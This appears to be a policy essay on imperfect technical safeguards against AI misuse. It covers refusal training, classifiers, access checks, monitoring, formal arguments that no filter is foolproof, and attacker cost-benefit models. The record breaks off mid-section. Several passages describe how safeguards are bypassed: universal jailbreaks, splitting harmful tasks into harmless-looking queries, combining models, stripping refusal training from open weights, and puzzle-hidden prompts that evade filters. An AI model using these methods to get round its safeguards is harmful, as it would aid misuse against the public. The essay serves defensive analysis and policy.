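# The role of imperfect technical safeguards in layered AI governance

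## Technical safeguards and the layers around them

Technical safeguards against AI misuse are measures, in an AI model or the service around it, that make it harder to do deliberate harm with the model or easier to catch someone who tries. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a bomb, or a company may check customers' identities before selling them access to a powerful model. Developers have invested more in these measures as their models have become more useful for dangerous work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of companies' defences by the research group FAR.AI, links this investment to models that have started to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds, and adds that governments increasingly expect robust safeguards.

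All of these measures have known weaknesses. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, Clifford judges none of the available methods wholly reliable. A partial safeguard stops some misuse but is known to be beatable, and on present evidence every technical safeguard is partial.

### Misuse, jailbreaks and access

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". A fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters is misusing it. The definition excludes accidents, such as a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug, and harm that results from an AI system's own aims without any person intending it. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that people will disagree about which outcomes are harmful, and they try to keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Their examples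 range from automated fraud to the Chinese government's use of AI in persecuting the Uyghurs, so governments as well as private criminals can misuse AI.

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks work only on a single question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, though each study sets its own cut-off for "most". Someone planning a serious attack would need answers to many questions, and with a universal jailbreak they would not have to find a new jailbreak for each one. FAR.AI's comparison uses the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, for each model and domain, to measure how good a company's defences are.

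The safeguards a developer can use depend on where the model runs. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or an API, a connection for other software. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international team, places both kinds on a seven-step scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose developers give away the weights, data and code without restriction.

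A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Sites that offer models for download, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but a determined person can often find another copy.

### The safeguards a request meets

Six safeguards do most of the work, and two of them are in place before any user types a word.

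The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. A model picks up its general knowledge in pre-training, when it processes text or images, and the developer can remove dangerous material beforehand. OpenAI, for instance, removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use the same controls, explains that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pre-training unless later training or the user supplies it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. They also cite evidence that it can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harm. But filtering is hard to do well because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and whether a given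 virology paper is harmful depends on the reader. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, but so far it has proved fragile. In studies that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse it.

Refusal training deals with the knowledge that remains. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly, which for a harmful request is a refusal. In adversarial training, developers also attack their own models, collect the prompts that succeed and train the model to refuse them. In a simple case, a user asks how to make a bomb from household materials and the model politely refuses. Harder cases depend on context the model lacks. A question about the best ways to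 hack a certain network may come from an intruder or from the people who defend it, and the wording can be the same.

When a request arrives, the service can first check who sent it. These access checks resemble the "know your customer" rules in banking. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could compare their users with lists of known scammers, or with the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations under trade restrictions. Access checks can also allow some users more access than others. In their example of a drug-discovery model that blocks highly toxic compounds, researchers working on antidotes could apply for approval to see those compounds.

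The next layer is a classifier, a separate automated system that blocks or flags harmful requests or answers. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. An attacker has to get past the classifier as well as the model's own training. Such filters can be crude. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, DALL-E 2 rejected a request for "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". This is a false positive, a legitimate request that a safeguard wrongly blocks. A later section discusses the harms of such errors.

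Some misuse cannot be detected from a single exchange. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone the victim trusts, and one such message can look much like a marketing email. Monitoring after the fact addresses this by keeping records and looking for patterns across many requests. The company can then investigate a user who generates suspicious messages week after week.

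If the suspicion holds up, the company can restrict or ban the account. The spear phisher then loses access to the model but keeps whatever he has already written with it. Bengio and colleagues point out that such enforcement sometimes catches the wrong people, including researchers testing the safeguards for good reasons.

Only data filtering and refusal training remain part of an open-weight model when someone downloads it. Access checks, monitoring and bans work only when a company controls access to the model, and someone who runs the model at home can leave out the classifiers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a safety filter that users could easily switch off. Users can also remove refusal training, but many lack both the skill and the motive to do so.

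Surveys of the field group these measures in slightly different ways. Bengio and colleagues use three groups: techniques for developing safer models, techniques for monitoring and controlling models in use, and tools for tracking AI's effects in the wider world. The last group includes watermarks, which are faint patterns that identify a picture or a text as machine-made. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is narrower. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from non-state actors, and maps five practices across three levels. Data filtering and post-training techniques, such as refusal training, are at the model level. Monitoring and access control are at the deployment level. Pre-release evaluation, which tests what a model can do, is at the governance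 level. It informs the developer's decision on whether to release the model, on what conditions and with which safeguards, but does not itself block anyone.

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, covers only model-level and system-level measures and leaves out organisational security and safety culture. Much of a company's defence, including these two areas, lies outside its software, and much more protection lies outside the company.

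### The misuse chain

All these measures can be placed along Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse Chain," which follows a misuse from beginning to end. Someone first needs the capabilities to carry out the misuse, and uses them. The misuse then causes harm, for example when people believe a fake image. Finally, society responds. Society can intervene at each stage, by changing who has which capabilities, by limiting the harm, or by dealing with the perpetrator and learning from the event.

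Attackers need many capabilities besides AI. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug-discovery system running on an old laptop could generate a list of more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours. The system predicted that some would be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. To use one, an attacker would still need the ingredients, a way to synthesise the compound and a way to spread it, and each of these is another place to stop the attack.

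Most technical safeguards act at the capability end of the chain, but some are most useful further along. A watermark can help a social media platform recognise and label a fake picture, though it does not prevent anyone from making one. A provider's records can lead the police to the person who committed a crime, even if the records did not stop it. Anderljung and Hazell describe such measures as amending the misuse so that later interventions are more likely to work, and they value them partly because they hardly disturb legitimate users.

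The non-technical layers span the whole chain. Company policy comes at the start because it determines which models are released and with what protection. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which commit them to specific safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. These commitments have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models that year after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone build a biological weapon. But most of the commitments are voluntary, and outsiders rarely check whether companies keep them.

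At the capability end, the law places duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. At the far end, the law punishes offenders. Breaking into a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison in the United States, and attempts are often punishable too. Law enforcement mostly finds and punishes people after the event, but good records can help it intervene while an attacker is still planning.

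Wider defences protect potential victims whatever tool an attacker uses. Software patching is the standard example. Once a supplier has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker gains nothing from an AI model that can find that flaw, and defenders can use the same kind of model to find it first. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit a software vulnerability in 2025. If an attack succeeds, a company with offline backups can restore its systems without paying a ransom. Well before a biological attack, firms that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which denies the attacker a capability that no chatbot can provide. In a brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum likewise treats society-level measures as a necessary complement to safeguards on models. Bengio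 and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well these wider defences work against AI-assisted attacks in particular.

Defence in depth means using several different safeguards so that one can still work when another fails. A later section examines when this approach works.

### Four kinds of attacker

A safeguard that stops one attacker may barely slow another. Developers' policies describe potential attackers in quite different terms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collected the descriptions from the published safety policies of twelve developers and found "novice" actors with a basic technical background, "low to medium resourced actors", professional hackers, terrorists and well-resourced states. Some policies discuss the dangers without describing any attacker. Four types of attacker are enough for most purposes.

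A curious user may spend an evening testing whether the safeguards will break, then post the result online. Since he intends no harm, his jailbreak is not misuse in the strict sense, but somebody else can copy it.

The low-skilled malicious user intends harm but lacks the knowledge to do much of it alone. Lone actors have already used AI models in planning mass shootings and bombings, according to FAR.AI's comparison. Uplift, the difference between what someone can do with a model and what they can do with other available tools, could be largest for this user, and company frameworks often set their thresholds by what a model would do for a novice. According to one policy in the taxonomy's survey, the modestly resourced actors who would gain most in chemical or biological weapons probably couldn't steal a model the way a skilled hacking group might.

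Organised criminals have money, time and colleagues, and they treat getting around a safeguard as a business expense. Fraud and extortion are profitable, so they can afford to keep trying after a ban, and they can divide the work among specialists. Terrorist groups are harder to classify, because some resemble the low-skilled user while others have the staff and patience of a criminal organisation but don't need to make a profit.

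A state has the most resources of any attacker. It can employ experts who need little help from a chatbot, and it may have its own models. It may also try to steal the weights of a hosted model, which would give it a copy without the developer's access checks, monitoring and bans. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

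The record of technical safeguards looks uneven. Bengio and colleagues' interim update of 2025 reported that sophisticated attackers still got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. In 2026, FAR.AI's testers found that some companies had hardened their defences, while others had models that a tester could jailbreak quickly and cheaply. The strength of the defences also varied with the subject of the request. An attacker who fails against one company's model can therefore try another's. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates these systems has to decide how much a safeguard is worth if someone can always beat it.

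## Why no safeguard can be foolproof

A safeguard is foolproof if no attacker ever gets past it and the system it protects stays useful. The first condition covers attackers with any budget, any level of skill and any number of attempts, so a single success means the safeguard is not foolproof. The second requires the system to still answer ordinary questions, including those in fields like biology and network security, where dangerous requests also come up.

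"Robust" and "secure enough" are weaker terms than "foolproof". A robust safeguard withstands attacks of a stated kind, or up to a stated effort, so robustness comes in degrees and testers can measure it. Calling a safeguard secure enough is a judgement about the remaining risk, given who is likely to attack and how much harm they could do. A good bicycle lock may hold out for ten minutes against power tools, which makes it robust and secure enough for most streets, but not foolproof. When the White House demanded an unbreakable model in 2026, it was asking for a foolproof one.

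A model that refuses every request is safe from attackers but useless. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a defence that swaps every prompt for one fixed safe prompt makes all outputs safe, but also gives every user the same reply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) likewise sets aside filters that reject everything and proves its results only about the rest. Any claim that foolproof safeguards are impossible therefore applies only to systems that people can still use. Narrow systems may be an exception. A railway assistant that can only pick from twenty prewritten answers about timetables probably cannot be made to help someone build a bomb, but a general-purpose model that helps with chemistry homework lacks that protection.

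There are four arguments that safeguards on general-purpose models cannot be foolproof. Each starts from different premises and applies to different safeguards.

### Mistakes at the boundary

Classifiers and models trained to refuse harmful requests both learn from examples to separate allowed requests from forbidden ones. Developers can supply only a limited number of examples, while users can type a practically unlimited range of requests, so the learned boundary is approximate. Some harmful requests will fall on the allowed side, and an attacker who keeps trying will find one.

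Vassilev (2025) notes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some models accept a library shelf's worth of text in a single prompt, and that no organisation has the resources to test every string of that length.

An approximate safeguard is not necessarily too permissive. A developer can move its boundary until nearly all its mistakes are refusals of legitimate requests, though this makes the system less useful and, past some point, not useful at all. Being approximate also doesn't rule out making both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals very rare.

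Bhatt and colleagues supply a proof for one kind of safeguard, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Call the wrapper D. Give every prompt x a score f(x) for how far it leads the model from acceptable behaviour, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper should have three properties:

- continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- utility preservation: D leaves safe prompts alone, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ;
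- completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

No wrapper can have all three properties if the space of prompts is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Any path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one reaches a first prompt, z, with a score of exactly τ. The wrapper leaves every prompt with a score below τ unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. Then f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete.

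Letting through a prompt exactly at the threshold is not a serious failure. The proof needs a further assumption to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through: near the threshold, the score must rise faster than the wrapper can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues observed this in two of the three models they tested. The bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes continuity, while most classifiers block prompts instead of rewriting them, and blocking is a discontinuous change. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters and safety training among the defences their theorem doesn't constrain. Their companion result for finite sets of prompts doesn't require continuity, but it shows only that a complete defence must treat some different prompts alike, which any refusal does.

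Even if a safeguard makes mistakes, an attacker still has to find them. If only one harmful request in a billion billion gets through, someone searching without a guide may never find it. In practice, however, the 2025 interim update found that sophisticated attackers often succeeded within ten attempts. This is a strong reason to expect findable mistakes in current safeguards, though it doesn't prove that every future safeguard must have them.

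### Intent is not in the text

A safeguard that receives only the text of a request can't help every defender and stop every attacker, because the two sometimes ask the same question. When a hospital's network engineer and a ransomware gang do so, the safeguard must either refuse both, which leaves the engineer without help, or answer both, which gives the gang what it asked for.

When the two texts are identical, this reasoning is conclusive. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests an easier case, in which the wording gives some clue to intent. Its prompts come in groups of three, one benign, one malicious and one dual-use, meaning that it fits either purpose. The prompts in a group share the same subject, task and level of detail, and differ only in intent. A well-calibrated model would answer the benign prompt fully, limit its help with the dual-use one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one.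 Current models struggled to do this, and they can hardly do better when the wording gives no clue.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity requests, tests for both help that advances an unauthorised attack and refusals that obstruct legitimate defence. Counting refusals alone would miss one of these types of error. The requests range from analysing a system's security to producing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

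A model also has options between answering and refusing, though. *OpenSafeIntent* found that models were safer when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task, and that keeping to general information about the risky topic was not enough. For example, an engineer who asks how intruders get into a server may do just as well with instructions for securing it. This reduces the overlap between what defenders and attackers need but can't remove it, because some defenders, such as people who test networks by attacking them with the owner's permission, need the same help as attackers.

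A provider can also use access checks to consider who is asking, as well as the text of the request. If it establishes that a customer works for a hospital, it can answer her question and refuse the same question from a stranger. This combination still isn't foolproof, because no identity check gives certainty about purpose. An approved customer may turn out to be an attacker, or an attacker may take over an approved customer's account. But an attacker now needs access to an approved account, which takes much more effort than typing a question.

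### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Some harmful tasks can be split into parts that each look harmless and have legitimate uses. A useful system will help with each part, and someone can then combine the answers. *LLM Censorship* (2023) raised this problem early, arguing that permissible outputs can combine into an impermissible one. A system could therefore pass every test of its individual answers and still contribute to an attack.

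A single question may reveal little about a user's intent. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, in an attack that left one person dead and seven injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

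Brown and colleagues then measured how much an attacker could gain from harmless-looking requests. They wanted questions that weak models get wrong and models with strong safeguards refuse to answer. They kept 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, and some in cybersecurity, from 4,800 machine-written candidates. Their simulated attacker could use a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with safeguards. They defined uplift as the share of questions the attacker answered correctly with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model answered correctly alone.

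When the attacker put the biology questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 directly, he got 1.3% of them right, because the model refused nearly all of them. When he asked only about harmless-looking parts of them, he got 50.6% right. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his score rose from 3% to 46%. It rose less with models that had refused fewer of the direct questions. These percentages are evidence that useful information gets through, but they don't measure how much harm would follow, because answering multiple-choice biology questions falls far short of making a weapon and some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

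Detectors had trouble with the individual prompts. Brown and colleagues scored each detector on how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the harmless-looking parts. Extra training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The best result on the parts, 0.86, came from a monitor that also considered the user's earlier requests, which supports monitoring accounts as well as prompts. But an attacker who adapted to the monitor could make it flag many more innocent users.

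A provider can monitor only its own customers, but an attacker may use several providers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that pairs of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. In that case, even a perfect detector would find nothing harmful in that model's outputs.

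The premise most open to doubt is that harmful tasks can be divided so easily. Somebody has to identify the parts, notice wrong answers and combine the results. A weak model could do this well enough for test questions. A long project that includes laboratory work may require judgement that neither a weak model nor a low-skilled attacker has, and the experiments didn't test such projects.

### Weights in other people's hands

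Refusal training works by changing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change those weights again and undo the training.

Researchers routinely use altered models of this kind. For an experiment on filters, Ball, Gluch and colleagues needed models that would answer harmful questions, so they used modified versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three families of open-weight models (*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, 2026, the conference version of their 2025 paper).

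The argument is weaker against data filtering, because whoever holds the weights has to supply the missing knowledge, and so needs to have it or know where to find it. That may be a serious obstacle for a novice but a small one for an expert, so data filtering is still not foolproof. The argument doesn't apply to a hosted model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, but it does if someone steals them.

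### A theorem about prompt filters

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models in one common arrangement, no improvement to the classifiers is enough to deal with mistakes at the boundary.

In the proof, a filter passes or rejects each prompt before it reaches a powerful model, which some prompts can lead into harmful output. The filter's makers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use. To count as useful, the filter has to let through nearly all of the wide variety of innocent prompts that users send.

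The filter must also run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if the filter were as capable as the model, people could use it instead, but would then have to ask how to make the filter safe. The assumption also fits current practice, because a large filter adds cost and delay. Their example is Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models such as GPT-5.

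The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to open, however many computers are used. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996. To open it, a computer takes a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut by using the two primes. Nobody has proved that everyone else must do all t squarings one after another, but decades of cryptographic experience suggest that they must.

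We can choose t so that the model has time to open a puzzle but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent ones. If a fast filter passes 99% of innocent prompts, it must therefore also pass about 99% of the harmful ones, because a noticeably lower rate would distinguish the two groups, which the theorem rules out.

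Ball and colleagues prove only that there exist models for which filtering fails. They designed the model in their proof for this purpose. It solves puzzles and obeys the instructions hidden inside, and they concede that such behaviour may seem contrived. They have not shown that Claude or Gemini is a model of this kind. They argue that the result still matters, because if an outside body wants to use one filter for every model without inspecting any of them, a single exception defeats the plan. They also point to a flaw in Ethereum, a system for contracts that run as software. The flaw had once looked like a theoretical edge case, but in 2016 thieves used it to steal more than $60 million.

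That answer applies to a regulator who can't look inside the models. Ball and colleagues conclude, among other things, that government auditors should have access to model weights. The answer is weaker for a developer guarding its own model, because the developer can study the model, train it to refuse, and check its answers as well as its prompts.

The paper's second theorem is about output filters and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but it concerns harm that is hard to recognise. The example given is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. An output filter is trivial to build, according to the paper, when a harmful answer is easy to recognise.

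The theorem on prompts doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, and neither theorem shows that a particular company's model is one of the bad cases. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system".

In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues added an experiment that tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. The result is good evidence that these two filters were weak, but little evidence about whether the theorem describes real models, because none of the prompts contained time-lock puzzles.

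### Arguments from undecidability

Other attempted proofs use mathematical logic. A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. *LLM Censorship* argues that judging a model's output by its meaning can be undecidable, and that better detection models therefore won't solve the problem. Even if so, a cautious checker can block any output it cannot confirm is harmless, so its only mistakes will be refusals of harmless text. The loss is again in usefulness, and undecidability does not establish how large that loss must be.

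Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) give a similar but much shorter proof in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they label a work in progress. They assume that a strong jailbreak classifier exists for the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak, where power means accuracy and alignment together. Attaching it, so that the model gives a safe reply whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak, would create a more powerful model. This contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful, so they conclude that no such classifier exists.

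The conclusion doesn't follow. If the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combination, so the original can still be the most powerful jailbreakable model and there is no contradiction. If the classifier is very good but imperfect, there is a contradiction, but it may only show that no most powerful jailbreakable model exists. There might always be a slightly more powerful one, just as there is always a larger number.

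Rao and colleagues also argue that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. By "stronger" they mean at least as good at everything and better at something. A small classifier that beats a large model at spotting jailbreaks is not weaker in this sense, so the claim doesn't apply to it. They tested the idea on only three models and three jailbreaks, which is too few to settle much. They leave open whether a specialised detector with access to records of past use can catch nearly all the jailbreaks that matter.

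Vassilev uses more careful mathematics, adapted from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. He shows that for any checker there is a true statement it cannot verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. But the statement in his proof has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", which concerns how far the prompt can be compressed. A filter can decide whether to block a request for bomb instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print it. The proof also doesn't require the model to be useful, so if it established his conclusion, it would also show that some prompts get past a model that refuses everything. His conclusion may well be true of any useful model, but the reasons for thinking so come from the other arguments and from the record of successful attacks.

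### Breakable in principle

None of these arguments establishes how much effort it would take to defeat a safeguard. Even when a proof shows that some prompt would defeat it, an attacker might find that prompt in an afternoon or never.

An attacker could in principle break most encryption by trying every key, but people still bank online because this would take far too long. The strength of AI safeguards is harder to estimate. Cryptographers can estimate how an attacker's work grows as keys get longer, while developers of AI safeguards have no such formula and have to measure that work by attacking their own systems or letting others do it. Where FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one rather than treating the model as unbreakable.

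The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, took a similar view when it publicised his proof in June 2026, calling AI guardrails "not foolproof". In the announcement, Vassilev describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new weaknesses, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. As he notes, his proof doesn't show attackers how to get past guardrails.

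Ordinary software isn't foolproof either, and banks and hospitals rely on large programs that contain undiscovered flaws. But once a flaw is discovered, programmers can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and test the result, and the old attack then fails against everyone who has installed the fix. A language model has no line of code that makes it answer a dangerous question. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and a developer who trains it to refuse one prompt can't be sure how it will respond to the same request in other words. Vassilev adds that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. A language model accepts ordinary language as input, and a request can be phrased in endless ways.

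Fixes for a hosted model can at least be quick. Quanta Magazine explains that a company can respond to a new jailbreak by filtering out the prompts, without retraining the model. Rao and colleagues are pessimistic about perfect detection, but they think an attack is not difficult to prevent once its strategy is known. Strategies the developer hasn't seen are the harder problem, and only testing can give it an idea of how much work an attacker would need to find one.

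## Friction, or raising the cost of misuse

Friction is the effort, money, time, skill or exposure that a safeguard adds to an attempt at misuse, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a phishing campaign may have to spend an evening looking for a jailbreak, open a new account after the company bans the first, or hand over identity documents that could lead the police to him.

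Friction makes misuse take more effort, while prevention makes it impossible. Data filtering comes close to prevention when a model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. Deterrence leaves the act as easy as before but threatens punishment afterwards, as a law against fraud does. Delay only moves the act to a later date. A developer that holds back a model for six months delays every attacker without making their work harder. One measure can have several of these effects. An identity check adds friction because it takes some effort to get past, and it may also deter a user who expects the company to report him.

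### Hard but not impossible

People who design locks and safes have long compared the time and money needed to break in with a thief's resources. Computer security adopted this comparison in the 1970s under the name "work factor". For example, a password of four letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who has to type each guess at a keyboard will probably give up, but a computer that tries a million a second will finish in under half a second.

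Even then, specialists knew that the work factor applied imperfectly to computers. An attacker often gets in through a mistake in the program instead of trying every key. It is very hard to predict how long someone will take to find a mistake, and AI safeguards have the same problem.

Legal scholars have had a similar idea. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, an essay on regulating the internet, uses the sale of pornography to children as an example. In a shop, laws, social disapproval and price all make it hard, though not impossible, for a child to buy pornography. The seller can also see that the customer is a child. A boy could put on a false moustache or walk on stilts, but costumes are expensive and don't fool many people. On balance, the restrictions work. On a website in the 1990s, however, a child's request looked the same as an adult's.

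Lessig's *The Constitution of Code* explains that law works through the threat of later punishment, while walls and software constrain people directly. A brick wall blocks a person's view whether or not they fear a fine. A hacker might get past the password screen of an online service, but most customers are not hackers, and the screen keeps them out as a wall would. Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or friction can therefore depend on the skill of the person trying to get past it.

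Bambauer (2012), also writing about law and the internet, urges scholars to give up the "myth of perfection" and accept that imperfect measures are often good enough. His examples are government filters. China pervasively blocks opposition politics, and Iran blocks nearly all pornographic sites. These cases show that a filter can change what most people see even if some people can get around it. But an AI company controls only its own service, whereas a government has power over every network in the country.

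### The attacker's calculation

Suppose an attacker weighs what he stands to gain against what he stands to lose. He will try if

p·V > c + d·L

where p is his chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, c is the cost of the attempt, d is his chance of being caught and L is what he loses if that happens.

A hypothetical extortionist hopes to make $20,000 and has a 10% chance of success. The attempt costs him $500 in money and time, and he has a 1% chance of being caught, which would cost him the equivalent of $50,000. His expected gain is $2,000 and his expected cost is $1,000, so he goes ahead. If a classifier cuts his chance of success to 4%, his expected gain drops to $800 and the attempt no longer pays. Better monitoring could also deter him, without blocking anything, if it raised his chance of being caught to 4% and so his expected cost to $2,500.

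A second extortionist with a richer victim hopes to make $200,000. Even with both measures in place, he can expect to gain $8,000 at a cost of $2,500, so the two together don't deter him.

Different safeguards change different terms:

| Term | What changes it |
|---|---|
| p, chance of success | Data filtering, refusal training and classifiers lower it. So does software patching, by removing the flaws an attacker needs. |
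| V, value of success | A safe but less detailed answer lowers it. So do a victim's offline backups, which make a ransom less likely. |
| c, cost of the attempt | Adversarial training, classifiers, identity checks and bans raise it. |
| d, chance of being caught | Monitoring, record-keeping and identity checks raise it. |
| L, loss if caught | A ban adds a little. Criminal penalties add much more, and they come from the law. |

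Classifiers appear twice because an attacker can try again. If each attempt costs $1 and one in a hundred works, he will spend $100 on average to succeed. A classifier that halves his success rate raises that to $200. It therefore lowers the chance of success (p) for someone who tries once, and raises the cost (c) for someone who keeps trying until he succeeds.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) apply much the same rule in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, their account of what Microsoft learned from red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They say the goal of security work is to raise the cost of a successful attack, ideally far above what the attacker would gain. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and note that regulation can also raise the cost by making companies follow strict security practices and by punishing offenders.

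At the time, most models were easy to jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this explains why real attackers seldom use harder methods. They cite an analysis of 100 web pages that seemed designed to evade an automated phishing detector, which found that the attackers had relied on simple tricks. This is a good reason for developers to block the easiest methods first. It doesn't show that attackers would give up once those methods were blocked, because they had little reason to try anything harder while easy methods worked.

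The inequality leaves out a good deal. Attackers act on what they believe about p and d, so monitoring they don't know about won't deter them, though it may still catch them. Some attackers aren't after money, and one who expects to die in the attack may not care about L at all, only about the chance of success and the cost of the attempt. V should count only the uplift from this model, which is small if another company's model would give the same help.

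### Who gives up

Attackers also differ in how much effort they will make. In an invented example, 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were easy. Of these, 900 give up after an hour, 90 after a week, and 10 never give up.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people trying to misuse a model, a safeguard that takes an hour to defeat stops up to 900, and one that takes a week stops up to 990. These are upper limits because some people will get lucky and others will find someone else's jailbreak. A safeguard that takes a month stops no more people than one that takes a week, because the remaining ten never give up.

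If all 1,000 people would do the same amount of harm, the week-long safeguard prevents up to 99% of it. But if each of the ten who don't quit would do a thousand times as much harm as each of the others, those ten would do 10,000 units of harm and the 990 who quit would have done 990, so the safeguard prevents only 9% of the total.

How much friction helps depends on the kind of misuse. The damage from petty fraud and fake explicit images is spread over many offenders, few of whom may be very committed, so modest friction could prevent much of it. With weapons that could kill thousands, a single success may outweigh all the attempts that friction prevented, so the number of people who gave up is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

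Even so, the last ten may be less of a problem than the arithmetic suggests. Someone who never gives up may still lack the skill to succeed. The most capable attackers, such as state laboratories, may need so little help from a model that blocking their access would prevent little harm. The hard cases are people who are persistent, dangerous and dependent on the model's help.

Friction also helps a company notice the attackers it fails to stop. If an attacker needs a week of attempts and the company has a 5% chance of noticing him on any given day, it has about a 30% chance of noticing him by the end of the week. An attacker who succeeds in ten minutes gives the company much less to notice. Honest users also meet some of this friction, which a later section covers.

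### Tablets and cold medicine

It is hard to measure what proportion of would-be misusers friction deters, because people who give up on misusing a chatbot leave little trace. The evidence is better for other dangerous goods.

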